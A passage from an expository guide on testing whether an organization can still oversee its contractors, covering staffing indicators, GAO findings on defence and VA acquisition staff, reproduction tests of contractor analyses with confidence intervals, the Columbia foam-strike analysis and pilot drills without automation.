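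The forum's guide lists 20 leading and 18 lagging indicators of this kind, about a dozen of which relate to oversight. The leading indicators include vacancies, the ratio of in-house staff to contractors, the percentage of posts held by qualified people, the number of sole experts, and the numbers of staff on temporary promotion or holding several roles. The lagging indicators include overtime, late work, missed training, attrition, and rework or unsatisfactory deliverables.

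Attrition is a lagging indicator of how an employer treats its staff, but a leading indicator of lost oversight, because an expert's resignation comes well before the first bad report that nobody challenges. Missed training is a leading indicator for the same reason. The count of unsatisfactory deliverables is ambiguous, as the regional flood agency's falling count of faults was. Overtime figures are useful only if staff report their overtime, and some at British Energy did not.

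### The same ratio with different people

Eight of the national flood agency's 20 overseers have 20 years in the role, and the other 12 have five years each. Those eight all take early retirement, and the agency immediately replaces them with eight recruits who have never checked a flood model.

| Count | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing ratio | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Spending per overseer | £3 million | £3 million |
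| Vacancies | 0 | 0 |
| Median years in role | 5 | 5 |
| Mean years in role | 11 | 3 |
| Share with under two years in role | 0% | 40% |

The first four rows do not change. Even the median stays the same, because the person in the middle of the list has five years' experience both before and after. The mean and the share of experienced staff both drop sharply, but an agency that reports only its staff ratio to the board would show no change for the year.

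The new team could catch far fewer errors than the original one. Suppose the consultancy makes 200 errors a year and each overseer checks an equal share of its work. If veterans catch 75% of errors, the middle group 50% and novices 20%, the original team catches 120 errors and misses 80, while the new team catches 76 and misses 124. These catch rates are invented, and the real ones can't be determined from a headcount.

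The warning in the last two rows also fades as time passes. Two years later, nobody has less than two years in the role and the mean has risen from three years to five. If the recruits have spent those years reading the consultancy's summaries, they may be little better at finding errors. The agency should keep the yearly figures and look at how much experience has left since a fixed date, because the current averages will recover long before the team's ability to find errors does.

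### Defence contracts and the staff nobody counted

The best-known use of these counts concerns the US Department of Defense. According to GAO's *Acquisition Workforce* (2009), testimony to a congressional subcommittee, the department's spending on goods and services more than doubled between 2001 and 2008, to $388 billion, while the number of its own civilian and military staff who worked on buying them fell by 2.6%, to nearly 126,000. Spending per person therefore rose from less than $1.5 million to about $3.1 million, far more than inflation can explain.

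The near-constant total hid changes among the 13 career fields into which the department sorted these staff. Some fields, such as test and evaluation, grew substantially, while others, including business, cost estimating and financial management, shrank dramatically. A department that loses its cost estimators will find it harder to tell whether a contractor's price is reasonable, even if it hires more testers. The number of Army staff who develop requirements, the descriptions of what the Army needs to buy, similarly fell by 22% between 2008 and 2017. When GAO's *Federal Acquisitions* (2018) reported this, the Army had agreed to assess what resources the work needed but had not yet done so.

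The 126,000 also left out contractors who helped the department buy from other contractors. An official told GAO that a first count had found 52,000 of them, about 29% of the total acquisition workforce. In the 66 programme offices that gave GAO their own figures, their share was 37% overall, ranging from 22% in the Army's offices to 49% at the Missile Defense Agency.

GAO concluded that missing information distorted the department's analysis of gaps in its workforce. The department did not know what skills its contractors were supplying and had incomplete information about the skills of its own staff. It based its estimates of staffing needs on the budget, so they were closer to what it could afford than to what it needed. Some programme offices told GAO that they had asked for more posts than they received.

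An office that needs 100 people and has 60 employees and 40 contractors is 40 short if it counts only employees, but has no gap if it counts everyone. The right count depends on what the contractors do. Contractors who process invoices may fill the gap. But if they evaluate other companies' bids, the office has handed part of its oversight to outsiders, and counting them as staff makes this harder to see.

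The contractor share is also more informative when an organization knows why it has risen. GAO asked the programme offices why they used contractors, and 30 gave reasons. Twenty-two cited a shortage of civilian staff with a particular expertise, 18 cited limits on civilian staffing, 15 cited how quickly or easily they could bring contractors in, and only one cited lower cost. In an earlier case study, GAO had found that an Army organization paid 17% to 27% more on average for contractors working as contract specialists than for its own employees doing equivalent work. So in many of these offices a high contractor share probably reflected skills that the government had already lost or could not hire.

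### Veterans Affairs and the vacancies that disappear

GAO's *Veterans Affairs* (2026) reports that VA committed more than $78 billion to contracts in the 2025 financial year, 166% more than in 2016 after adjusting for inflation. VA's main contracting organizations had the equivalent of 3,050 full-time contracting officials in April 2025 and 2,588 by the end of November, a 15.2% fall through resignations, early retirements and a hiring freeze.

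At the 2025 level of spending, the loss raises average spending per official by 18%, from $25.6 million to $30.1 million. GAO had already reported in 2018, before these cuts, that workload made it difficult for VA officials to ensure that contractors kept to their contracts. In 2025 the leaders of several VA contracting organizations told GAO that they had gaps in key roles, and some had paused or scaled back parts of their work.

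The vacancy rate could soon stop reflecting this loss. VA officials expected the empty contracting posts to stay empty and said the planned reorganization would probably eliminate them. If all 3,050 posts had been full in April, the vacancy rate in November would have been 462 ÷ 3,050, or 15%. Deleting the 462 posts would reduce the rate to zero, although VA would have hired nobody and the contracts would still need managing. An organization can prevent this by measuring vacancies against a baseline that changes only when its activities do, and by recording the reason for every post it removes.

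Average spending per official is just as misleading. One VA unit, the Strategic Acquisition Center, accounted for almost $44 billion of the contracts and had 171 officials in November, or about $257 million each. Other VA organizations handled about $14 million per official. This 18-fold difference is not a reliable measure of workload, because almost $32 billion of the center's total was in five contracts for community care. One very large contract can take less checking than a hundred small ones, or more if it is complicated, and its price does not show which.

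GAO's figures cover employees in the government's contracting job series. VA's wider acquisition workforce also includes programme managers and contracting officers' representatives, who help oversee contracts. A ratio based only on the contracting series could improve while the people who see the contractor's work every day were leaving.

### Why two correct counts can differ

Accurate headcounts of the same organization can differ. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) reports that the Defense Department's civilian staff fell by 78,375 (9.9%) during 2025, from 793,155 to 714,780. A few weeks later, DefenseScoop (2026) described another GAO report that put the loss at 82,940 (10.7%), from 778,188 in December 2024. The starting figures differ by about 15,000 people. GAO explains that its totals depend on how it collects the data and which employees it includes, and that the first report counted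 employees in nonpay status, whom some of its other reports exclude.

An organization that switches between the two counts from one year to the next will see a gain or loss that never happened, even though neither count is wrong. It should write the definition next to the number, with the date and the kinds of staff included. Simple mistakes matter too. For example, the sample table in the nuclear guide from the previous section gives totals of 14 and 15 for columns that add up to 9 and 12.

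Headcounts can also record a loss months late. In 2025 the US government offered its employees "deferred resignation", under which most of those who accepted would go on paid leave and formally resign by 30 September. The Defense Department approved about 53,200 applications to two such programmes. Its headcount declined slowly to 771,171 on 1 September, then dropped by 40,799 in a month. Many of those people had probably stopped working in the spring or summer, but a staffing ratio calculated in August would have included them because they were still on the payroll.

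Turnover was misleading in the same period. Between January and August the department recorded about 14,400 fewer departures than usual for those months. Officials told GAO that some people who would have left anyway may have waited for the better offer. An analyst who relied on the turnover rate would have concluded that staff were unusually likely to stay, just before the largest departures of the year. The number of approved resignations would have been a much earlier indicator.

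A department-wide total is also too broad to show what happened to the department's overseers. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, whose auditors examine defence contractors, obtained an exemption for its auditors from the first deferred resignation programme. It did not ask for one from the second because the Secretary of Defense had said that exemptions should be rare, and exempting auditors would have covered a large part of its workforce. The agency also repeatedly asked for permission to hire auditors during the hiring freeze, and warned in August that disruption to contract audits could lead to financial losses and a greater risk of noncompliance.

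US law requires the Department of Defense to analyse seven effects, including those on workload, readiness and cost, before it cuts planned civilian staffing. GAO examined 14 parts of the department that had planned cuts in 2023–2025, and only the Missile Defense Agency could document an analysis of all seven. The list does not include the ability to oversee contractors, so even a complete analysis might have missed a loss of that ability.

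### Whether more staff bring better results

A staffing ratio is worth tracking only if it is related to how the work turns out. The most useful evidence is on American road projects. In *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs*, Liscow, Nober and Slattery (2024) surveyed state transport officials and the companies that build and maintain the roads, then compared the answers with the costs of individual projects in their own dataset. A lack of capacity in the transport department and a lack of competition for contracts seemed to raise costs most.

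*Procurement and infrastructure costs* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution that quotes the first version of the study, reports that a state whose transport staff got a neutral rating had costs per mile almost 30% higher than one with better-rated staff. The researchers also estimate that one more department employee per 1,000 residents goes with 26% lower costs. That is a large increase in staff, since a state of five million people would have to hire 5,000 more employees.

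Construction Briefing's *Why contractor consolidation and public cutbacks drive up US road build costs* reports Liscow's argument that project plans get worse when a department has too few staff or hands the work to consultants who know little about the institution and have different incentives. Poor plans need correcting after construction has started, and in the study each such change is associated with an extra $25,000 per mile. If he is right, much of the damage happens at the specification stage, before an overseer has any contractor's work to reject.

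The study cannot show that hiring staff would cut costs, because states differ in many ways at once. Where construction wages are high, for example, roads cost more and engineers are harder to recruit into government, so high costs and understaffing would appear together even if neither caused the other. The quality ratings may also partly reflect the costs they are supposed to explain, because an official or contractor who has watched projects go over budget may rate the department's staff poorly for that reason.

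Officials are likely to welcome an argument for larger departments, and 88% of them named understaffing as a concern, compared with 59% of contractors. The contractors' agreement is more persuasive because they have less to gain from a bigger department. But a majority opinion does not establish the cause of high costs.

Accounts differ on the size of the survey. Construction Briefing gives 123 officials and 211 contractors, while McCahill (2023), in *Investments in DOT staff can lower project costs*, gives a total of more than 400. The researchers first posted the paper in September 2023 and revised it as recently as February 2026, so the figures may come from different versions.

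Some of the research does not compare states. Using administrative data from California, Liscow and colleagues found that which engineer was assigned to a road-resurfacing project explained a meaningful share of its cost. Differences between states in wages, climate or law cannot explain this result, because all the engineers worked for the same department. Harder projects might still go to particular engineers. If the finding holds, staffing ratios leave out an important influence on cost, because replacing a good engineer with a poor one would raise costs without changing the ratio.

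This research measures cost, and a cheap road may still be badly built. It does not measure how many of a contractor's errors the state's staff caught. It supports the view that staffing and skill affect what a client gets for its money. It is reasonable to guess that they also affect safety and the quality of an analysis, but the road data cannot show whether they do.

### Why there is no general safe ratio

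A safe staffing ratio would be more useful to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, than to most organizations. Under a programme that began in 2005, the FAA lets approved companies, including Boeing, carry out some certification work on its behalf. Company employees, known as unit members, do this work, and FAA staff oversee them. The staffing ratio for Boeing would be the number of FAA staff who oversee the company divided by the number of its unit members.

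It would first need reliable information about the unit members. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2011), the internal auditor of the US Department of Transportation, reported that the FAA had previously approved each appointment, but that under the new programme companies chose their own unit members once the FAA had approved their selection process. FAA offices tracked members differently, and only three of the five the auditors visited used an FAA database to check candidates' past performance.

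Even an accurate headcount would leave out most of what determines the workload. In a later audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had no comprehensive process for deciding how many staff it needed to oversee these companies. Its staffing model lacked detailed data on each company's size and location, the type of work and the complexity of the projects. A staff ratio has the same weakness because it gives equal weight to someone who approves cabin fittings and someone who approves flight controls.

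The FAA had been trying for years to solve a similar problem with its airline inspectors. In 2006 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that the FAA's method for deciding how many inspectors it needed, and where, was ineffective. The FAA introduced a new model in October 2009. The crash of a Colgan Air flight that February had raised concerns about whether the FAA had enough inspectors, and in 2010 Congress told the DOT Office of Inspector General to examine how the agency assigned them.

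According to Flying's *GAO Questions the FAA Office of Aviation Safety's Workforce Oversight*, the FAA identified the critical competencies that inspectors and engineers needed when it hired them, but did not regularly assess whether they still had them. Even with a perfect staffing model, the FAA would not have known how many of them could do the job.

The British nuclear guide tells licence holders to keep the ratio of employees to contractors under review and treats a high ratio of contractors as a vulnerability, but it gives no number for what counts as high either. An existing site can go by its own record at a known staffing level. A new organization can use figures from similar sites, as long as it also considers how well those sites perform and what rules they work under.

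To justify a general minimum staffing ratio, an industry would need data from many organizations that do comparable work at different ratios, including how many errors each one's overseers miss. Most organizations know their ratio, but hardly any measure the missed errors. Until they test their overseers, they can only compare their current ratio with their own past ratios, which is little help if they began counting after their veterans had retired.

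## Redoing a sample of the contractor's analysis

An organization can test its overseers' skill directly by having them take a sample of the contractor's finished analyses and try to reproduce the results without the contractor's help. This reproduction test costs far more than a headcount, but a team that has lost its experienced members can't pass it just by filling their posts.

### How to run the test

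The national flood agency from the previous section receives 240 analyses a year from its consultancy, each estimating how high a river would rise in a particular flood. Someone outside the oversight team draws 20 of them with a random-number generator. Overseers should not pick the sample themselves, because they are likely to choose analyses they remember or ones with tidy files. The person who draws the sample also randomly assigns each analysis to be redone by someone whose job includes checking such work. If the agency asked for volunteers, its best modeller might redo most of the analyses, and the score would mostly reflect her skill.

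Two good modellers seldom get exactly the same water level, so the agency decides before the work starts how large a difference to ignore. If a difference of 10 centimetres would not change the decision to raise an embankment, results within 10 centimetres count as the same. If the agency waits until it has seen the results, it will be tempted to accept a difference of 18 centimetres.

The agency also sets a time limit, say five working days for each analysis. Given three months, an engineer who knows little about flood models could learn enough to reproduce one. That would be good training, but the agency wants to know what its staff can do now, and they normally have only days to review a report.

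The overseers receive the specification and the input data but not the consultancy's answer. Someone who knows the consultancy's answer was 4.2 metres will probably look for mistakes until the model produces 4.2 metres, then stop. The overseers are also not allowed to contact the consultancy. If a file is missing, they tell the organizer, who logs the gap.

For each analysis, the organizer records whether the overseer reproduced the result, how many days it took and who did it. Two people should each attempt some of the same analyses independently. If one succeeds and the other does not, the quality of the agency's checking depends on who receives the report.

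The agency should record the reason for each mismatch, because a mismatch does not always mean that the overseer lacks skill. The consultancy may have made an error that the overseer avoided, in which case oversight worked and the agency should record a success. Or the consultancy may have left out something the overseer needed. The IAEA's *Knowledge Management Perspectives on Outsourcing in Operating Nuclear Power Plants* describes a supplier's failure to hand over all the required information as the simplest and most common way for a plant to lose knowledge through outsourcing. The agency should therefore keep analyses with missing files in the total, since dropping four of them could turn 16 matches out of 20 into 16 out of 16.

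The test takes up to 20 × 5 = 100 working days, or 750 hours at 7.5 hours a day. If each of the agency's 20 overseers has 1,190 available hours a year, as in the earlier staffing calculation, that is about 3% of their combined time (750 ÷ 23,800). The hours also count as practice.

### What each depth proves

Overseers can redo an analysis at four depths, and a success proves something different at each.

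| Depth | What the overseer does | What success proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough hand calculation | Estimates the water level from a few figures | The overseer knows what controls the result and would notice a very wrong one | Whether the overseer could find a moderate error |
| Rerun with the contractor's model | Loads the consultancy's files and runs them | The files are complete and the overseer can operate the software | Whether the overseer understands the model |
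| Separate model | Builds a new model from the same data | The overseer can choose assumptions and defend them | Whether the overseer would notice bad data |
| Full redo from raw data | Starts from the original measurements and records | The overseer can also judge how the consultancy selected and corrected its data | Whether the measurements themselves were right |

An overseer can roughly check a reported flood depth with a simple calculation. A river's flow is its width times its depth times its speed, so a flood carrying 600 cubic metres of water a second down a channel 100 metres wide at 2 metres a second is 600 ÷ (100 × 2) = 3 metres deep. If the consultancy reports 1.5 metres, it needs to explain the difference. But the overseer has to guess the speed, and a 10% error in that guess changes the depth by about 30 centimetres, so this method cannot settle a dispute over 20 centimetres.

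A rerun proves less about the overseer's skill than a hand calculation does, because the overseer may only have followed the instructions in the consultancy's file. It looks more impressive because it matches the consultancy's answer to the last decimal place. The organizer can make a rerun more informative by asking the overseer to change one assumption, such as the roughness of the river bed, and to write down beforehand which way the water level will move and by roughly how much.

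The two deepest versions test the ability to do the work, the deepest of the three levels of skill described at the start. They also take the longest, so an agency might do a rough calculation for all 20 analyses and build a separate model for only five. It should report the two scores separately, because a combined average would change with the proportion of easy and hard tests.

### What a score of 16 out of 20 shows

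Suppose the overseers build a separate model for each of the 20 analyses in the sample and reproduce 16 of them, or 80%. The agency wants to know the reproduction rate for all the work that could have been sampled, and a different 20 analyses would probably have given a different rate.

If the staff could reproduce only half of all such analyses, they would score 16 or more by luck only about 6 times in 1,000. If they could reproduce 60%, it would happen about once in 20. So a true rate of 50% is hard to believe after a score of 16, while 60% is possible with some luck. Staff who could reproduce 90% would score 16 or lower about 13 times in 100, but staff who could reproduce 97% would do so only about 3 times in 1,000.

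A 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates that fit the score reasonably well. For 16 out of 20 it runs from about 58% to 92%. The "95%" describes the method: if many agencies ran tests like this one and calculated their intervals in the same way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. Wilson's formula, which suits small samples, gives these figures:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

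Here p is the score (0.8), n is the sample size (20) and z is 1.96, the value for a 95% interval. The result is 0.752 ± 0.168, or about 58% to 92%. A stricter method gives 56% to 94%, so the exact ends matter less than the width.

The interval is so wide that a serious decline could go unnoticed. Suppose the agency's staff reproduce 13 out of 20 analyses the next year, a rate of 65% with an interval of 43% to 82%. Even a drop that large could be chance, because two samples of 20 would differ by three or more analyses about a third of the time if the staff were equally good in both years. Testing 100 analyses would narrow the interval around 80% to between 71% and 87%, about half the width, but would take five times the work.

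Most agencies lack the resources for that, but they can combine several years' samples and look at the rest of the record. If the score stays at 16 but the typical time rises from two days to four, and the successes come from fewer people each year, the agency may be losing competence even though the percentage hasn't changed. The interval accounts only for chance in which analyses were drawn. If the overseers chose the easy analyses or had help, no formula will correct the score.

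### Regulators that redo other people's analyses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, redoes parts of the safety analyses that companies submit to it. The companies are not its contractors, but its reviewers also have to judge other people's work. The NRC's *Confirmatory Analysis Job Aid* (2016), a short guide for staff who reviewed new reactors, told them to redo a sample of an applicant's analyses. The usual reasons were that the design was new, the applicant had departed from an accepted method, or staff needed to confirm how equipment would respond to an accident. A reviewer might take the design parameters from the application, build a new input file, run it through a standard computer code and compare the results with the applicant's.

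The NRC gives reviewers two warnings that are useful in any reproduction test. They should avoid overly cautious assumptions, because a pessimistic reviewer will get a worse result than a realistic applicant even if both understand the reactor perfectly. They should also not base a decision on their own calculation alone, and must ask the applicant to explain any significant difference in results.

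The NRC chooses its cases by judgement, considering novelty and safety, so its calculations cannot provide an overall success rate for its reviewers. It also allows its own research staff or contractors to do the calculation when the reviewing office lacks the resources or experience, and the job aid has no step for recording who did the work or how long it took. An organization that copied this practice would learn about the applicant's reactor but little about its own staff's competence.

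The NRC keeps its own computer codes so that it can redo such analyses. The NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations*, a web page about new kinds of reactor fuel, lists codes for fuel behaviour, the flow of water and heat, neutron behaviour, and severe accidents. The agency has to keep developing these codes because the new fuels have properties that older versions did not cover. To get the data it needs, it is working with the US Department of Energy, an industry research institute and the companies that make the fuel, so some of the data will come from firms whose work it has to judge.

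Owning the tools does not guarantee a good review either. A 1996 independent assessment of the Maine Yankee nuclear plant raised issues that NRC staff had to plan how to resolve, including the adequacy of their own reviews of analysis codes (NRC, 1997).

The US Department of Defense uses independent cost estimates in a similar way. An office separate from the people running a major weapons programme makes its own estimate of the programme's cost. Nobody can check either estimate against the actual cost until years later, so the exercise mainly shows whether the government still has people who can build an estimate and argue for it. The department's cost-estimating workforce shrank sharply in the 2000s, according to GAO, so the number and experience of the estimators matter as much as their estimates.

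In its annual stress tests, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses its own models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. The largest banks also run the scenario through their own models. The comparison is between separate models, but the Federal Reserve gets much of its loan data from the banks, so an error in a bank's records can affect both results.

Banks are also expected to check their models, including the ones they buy. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on this with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It describes "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. A bank that cannot easily examine a model's theory can compare the model with others. Even if a vendor keeps its code or data secret, the bank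 should understand the model's design and test its results. The guidance is not binding, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and does not cover generative or agentic AI models.

### The analysis of the debris that struck Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 81 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers analysed the strike while the crew was in orbit.

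NASA had handed most shuttle operations to a contractor, United Space Alliance, and Boeing analysts worked out how much damage the foam could have done. They used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles that protect a shuttle from heat:

depth = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, ρ is its density and V is its speed at right angles to the surface. V* is the speed the debris needs to break the tile's coating, and S and T are the strength and density of the tile. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments. If the debris's shape and everything else stay the same, doubling the diameter doubles the predicted depth.

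Engineers had established that the formula worked for diameters from 0.4 to 2 inches, and the analysts entered 6. The density, speed and ratio of length to diameter were within limits, so someone glancing down the list would have seen only one figure out of range. The problem is more obvious from the volumes, since the test pieces were no larger than 3 cubic inches and the board's best estimate of the foam was 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large. The analysts at first believed the foam could be 640 times as large as the largest test pieces. The tests also used single tiles, while the shuttle had groups of tiles.

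Boeing had certified the engineer who ran Crater, and he had formal training, but he had used the program only twice before and had reservations about using it for this piece of foam. Boeing had just finished moving responsibility for Crater from engineers in Huntington Beach, California, who had years of practice with it, to its office in Houston. This was the first flight without the Huntington Beach engineers' direct involvement, and the engineer who ran Crater did not consult them.

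Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. The team that assessed the debris, which included NASA engineers, discounted the result for two reasons. In tests with small pieces, Crater had predicted more damage than occurred, so engineers called it "conservative". Crater also ignored a denser layer at the bottom of the tile. The board said the team had no theoretical or experimental validation for assuming that Crater was still conservative for a piece 400 times larger.

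The team had a similar problem with the reinforced panels on the front edge of the wing, where the fatal damage occurred. Its formula, which engineers had tested in 1984 with small pieces of ice, predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one scenario, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is lighter than ice, the team judged that it would not penetrate, although some engineers were uncomfortable with this.

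On 24 January, contractor staff presented the results to the manager of the NASA office that gave the mission engineering advice. They stressed that they were using Crater far outside the data it was based on. An hour later he summarized the findings for the mission's senior managers without showing the charts. He mentioned the uncertainty, but he also called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and reported no threat to the flight. The board noted that nobody at the meeting asked a technical question, and that neither group of managers asked for a written analysis. Two days later, NASA's co-chair of the assessment team, who had earlier pressed for photographs of the wing, accepted the last part of the analysis after Boeing engineers told him they were confident in it.

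The board wrote that using Crater in such a different situation had weakened NASA's ability to predict the damage in ways that the team's engineers "did not fully comprehend". Spaceflight Now also lists the finding that NASA's tools, including Crater, were inadequate to evaluate debris damage to the shuttle's heat protection. More capable computer codes existed, but NASA and Boeing had not approved them because matching their results to tests first would have taken time. With no second model ready, NASA could not have made a proper independent calculation in the days it had.

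Besides a lack of skill, the board blamed managers who already believed that foam was harmless and who made the engineers prove that the shuttle was unsafe. But the case shows how reproduction tests of different depths differ in practice. A NASA engineer who reran Crater with the same inputs would have got the same answer and might have felt reassured. Comparing the two sizes, 1,200 and 3, needs no program and leads to the right question of whether a formula never tested at the larger size can be relied on to overstate the damage.

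### Passing the test without being able to judge the work

Crater also shows that random sampling can miss unusual uses of a model. Engineers had normally used it for small pieces of debris, usually ice. If NASA had drawn 20 past Crater analyses at random, its staff might have reproduced every one and still not known what would happen with a piece of foam 400 times larger. The Federal Reserve warns banks that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk and calls for further analysis. An organization can reserve a few places in its sample for unusual work and report those results separately, since they weren't chosen at random.

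Reproducing a result does not prove it right, because both analyses may rely on the same wrong input. If the regional flood agency had rerun the consultancy's model, or built its own from the same survey, it would have used the surveyor's wrong height for the embankment. Even a full redo from the surveyor's notes might have repeated the error. Only someone who measured the embankment again would have found it, so the organizer should measure a few inputs independently. The Federal Reserve similarly tells banks to consider the risk from models that share assumptions, data or methods.

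Shared errors matter less for measuring staff skill than for judging the contractor's work. An overseer who builds a sound model from bad data has still shown some skill. But the test gives only partial evidence about the consultancy's work, so the agency should not tell its board that 80% of the consultancy's analyses are correct.

Overseers can also learn the test. If the consultancy's files include good instructions, staff will get better at following them each year, and the score will rise even if nobody understands the model any better. It helps to interview overseers afterwards, asking which input they trusted least and what would have happened without a particular step. Someone who only followed the instructions will usually struggle to answer.

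The easiest way for an agency short of modellers to get a high score is to pay a second consultancy to redo the sample. This is a reasonable way to find the first consultancy's mistakes, but it doesn't measure the competence of the agency's own staff, who now have two analyses to judge. If 16 of 20 reproductions succeed but an outside firm did five of the 16, the staff's own score is 11 out of 20, or 55%.

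### Whether an owner has to be able to redo the work

A nuclear operator could fail to reproduce a contractor's analysis and still meet ONR's standard, which requires only the ability to challenge that analysis. A practical reason to accept this is that, according to the IAEA, bringing many of a plant's processes in-house would be prohibitively expensive or unrealistic.

Since 1983 the NRC has had a process for qualifying US plant owners to go beyond redoing a sample and perform their own safety analyses. NRC staff proposed changes to it in a paper to the commissioners (NRC 1999). The process shows that some owners can do such work, but not that every owner should.

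The Columbia case partly supports ONR. A manager who had never run Crater could still have asked the most useful question about it, which was what range its tests covered. But someone who had run it for years would have been more likely to know why engineers called it conservative and where that stopped being true. The tile expert whom NASA's managers trusted was not an expert on the reinforced panels, and the board found that the managers never questioned the limits of his knowledge.

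ONR's standard seems right for any single analysis but risky as a rule for a whole subject. If nobody on an owner's staff has redone a particular kind of analysis for years, a reproduction test is a good way to find out how much of their skill remains.

An organization can also use the test to check whether ONR's concession is safe for its own staff. Before the redo begins, overseers who will not take part read the specification and write down the three assumptions they expect to affect the result most. The people redoing the analysis then vary each assumption and measure how far the result moves. Suppose the overseers at the flood agency all name the rainfall estimate, which moves the water level by 10 centimetres, and none names the roughness of the river bed, which moves it by 40. In a review meeting, they would have questioned the wrong assumption. If they name the right assumptions year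 after year, the agency has some evidence that they can challenge the work without being able to do it.

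## Drills and exercises without the usual help

An unaided drill can test any part of an overseer's job, whereas redoing a contractor's analysis tests only one. In such a drill, people do a task without the contractor, automation or AI they normally rely on, and an organizer scores how well they do. Airline pilots, naval officers and reactor operators take such tests in simulators, and researchers have begun to test doctors and programmers without their AI tools. The evidence on pilots is especially useful because they spend most of a flight supervising an autopilot, much as an overseer checks a contractor's work, and both may have to take over the work themselves.

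### Designing a drill

When a storm is coming, the consultancy sends the national flood agency a forecast of how high each river will rise, and the agency decides which towns to warn. To test whether its overseers could make that decision without the forecast, the agency gives each of them only the rainfall and river readings from a past storm and three hours to answer. The organizer can then score each answer against how high the rivers actually rose.

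A skill is worth drilling if staff no longer use it in everyday work but the agency would need it if the usual help failed. The baseline should list these skills. The agency would learn little from drilling staff on something they do every week, because they would score well.

Removing all the usual help is difficult, because an overseer without the forecast may still have last year's report on the same river or a colleague who remembers the storm. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) gave every pilot the same copilot, who worked for the researchers. He carried out instructions but pointed out no problems and suggested no solutions. The researchers also chose an airport where most of the pilots had never flown.

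The agency should base the pass standard on past performance. Suppose it made its own forecasts until four years ago, and 18 of the last 20 were within 30 centimetres of the river's actual peak. It can set 30 centimetres as the standard and expect a team as good as the old one to pass about nine times in ten, if the storms are about equally difficult. An agency without such records can ask forecasters elsewhere to take the same drill and base the standard on their results. The agency should set the standard before the drill, as it does for a reproduction test.

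With 20 overseers, the agency can test everyone in 60 hours of staff time, compared with up to 750 hours for the reproduction test. A larger organization can test a random sample, which would show how good its staff are overall but not which individuals need practice.

Staff should know that the agency holds drills and what it does with the scores, but not when a drill will happen or which storm it will use. A conscientious overseer given a week's notice will spend it reading about flood forecasting, so the score will show what staff can do after a week's preparation. That is a fair test if the agency is worried about the consultancy's contract ending, but it overstates how ready staff are if the worry is that the consultancy's computers will fail during a storm.

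Drills should be frequent enough that the skill doesn't fade between them, and some skills fade faster than others. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying and tested them four months later. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognizing abnormal situations. American rules reflect this difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly alone by looking out of the window, but after six months without flying a pilot is no longer allowed to fly by instruments.

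If forecasting skill lapses four months after the last practice and the agency holds one drill a year, its overseers will be below standard for eight months of the year, even if each drill fully restores the skill. Since the agency won't know at first how quickly the skill fades, it could start with a drill every three months and lengthen the interval only while scores don't drop.

### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

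The 16 pilots in the Casner study flew Boeing 747-400s for U.S. airlines and averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. In a simulator, they flew with three levels of help. At the highest level, the autopilot flew the aircraft. At the middle level, the pilots moved the controls themselves, following on-screen commands from a system called a flight director, while another system managed the engines. At the lowest level, they had only the basic instruments.

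The pilots' handling of the aircraft held up reasonably well, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised without any of these aids. During the approach to the airport, the level of help made no significant difference to how well they kept to their course, height and speed. Surprisingly, in the climb after an abandoned landing, pilots with partial help strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions, compared with 2 of 32 with no help. The researchers had seen hints of trouble with partial help earlier in the flight, and suspected that some pilots did not fully understand the automatic engine control when they used it without the autopilot. An organization that drills only for the complete loss of a contractor or system could miss similar problems that arise when only part of the help is lost.

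The pilots did much worse at the thinking that flying requires. The researchers took away the computer that tracks the aircraft's position and shows what comes next, and had the pilots navigate with radio beacons, as pilots used to. All 16 said they had learned this method thoroughly, but none still practised it.

| Task without the navigation computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
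| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final course to the runway | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

The pilots remembered how to work the equipment. Most of the serious errors happened because they did not check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error.

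The researchers also secretly switched off the warnings that tell pilots when an instrument has failed, then made some instruments give false readings. When the altimeter went wrong, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared the reading with the cockpit's other altimeters. Twelve followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight did so at least four times. Overseers could fail in the same way, by remarking that a flood level looks odd and then approving the report. A drill should therefore score what people do after they notice a problem.

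About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and this relationship accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they leave it to run. If so, overseers could stay sharp by following the contractor's work closely. But the evidence is a correlation among 16 people tested once, and pilots with weaker navigation skills may find it harder to follow the flight.

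### Recent practice and long experience

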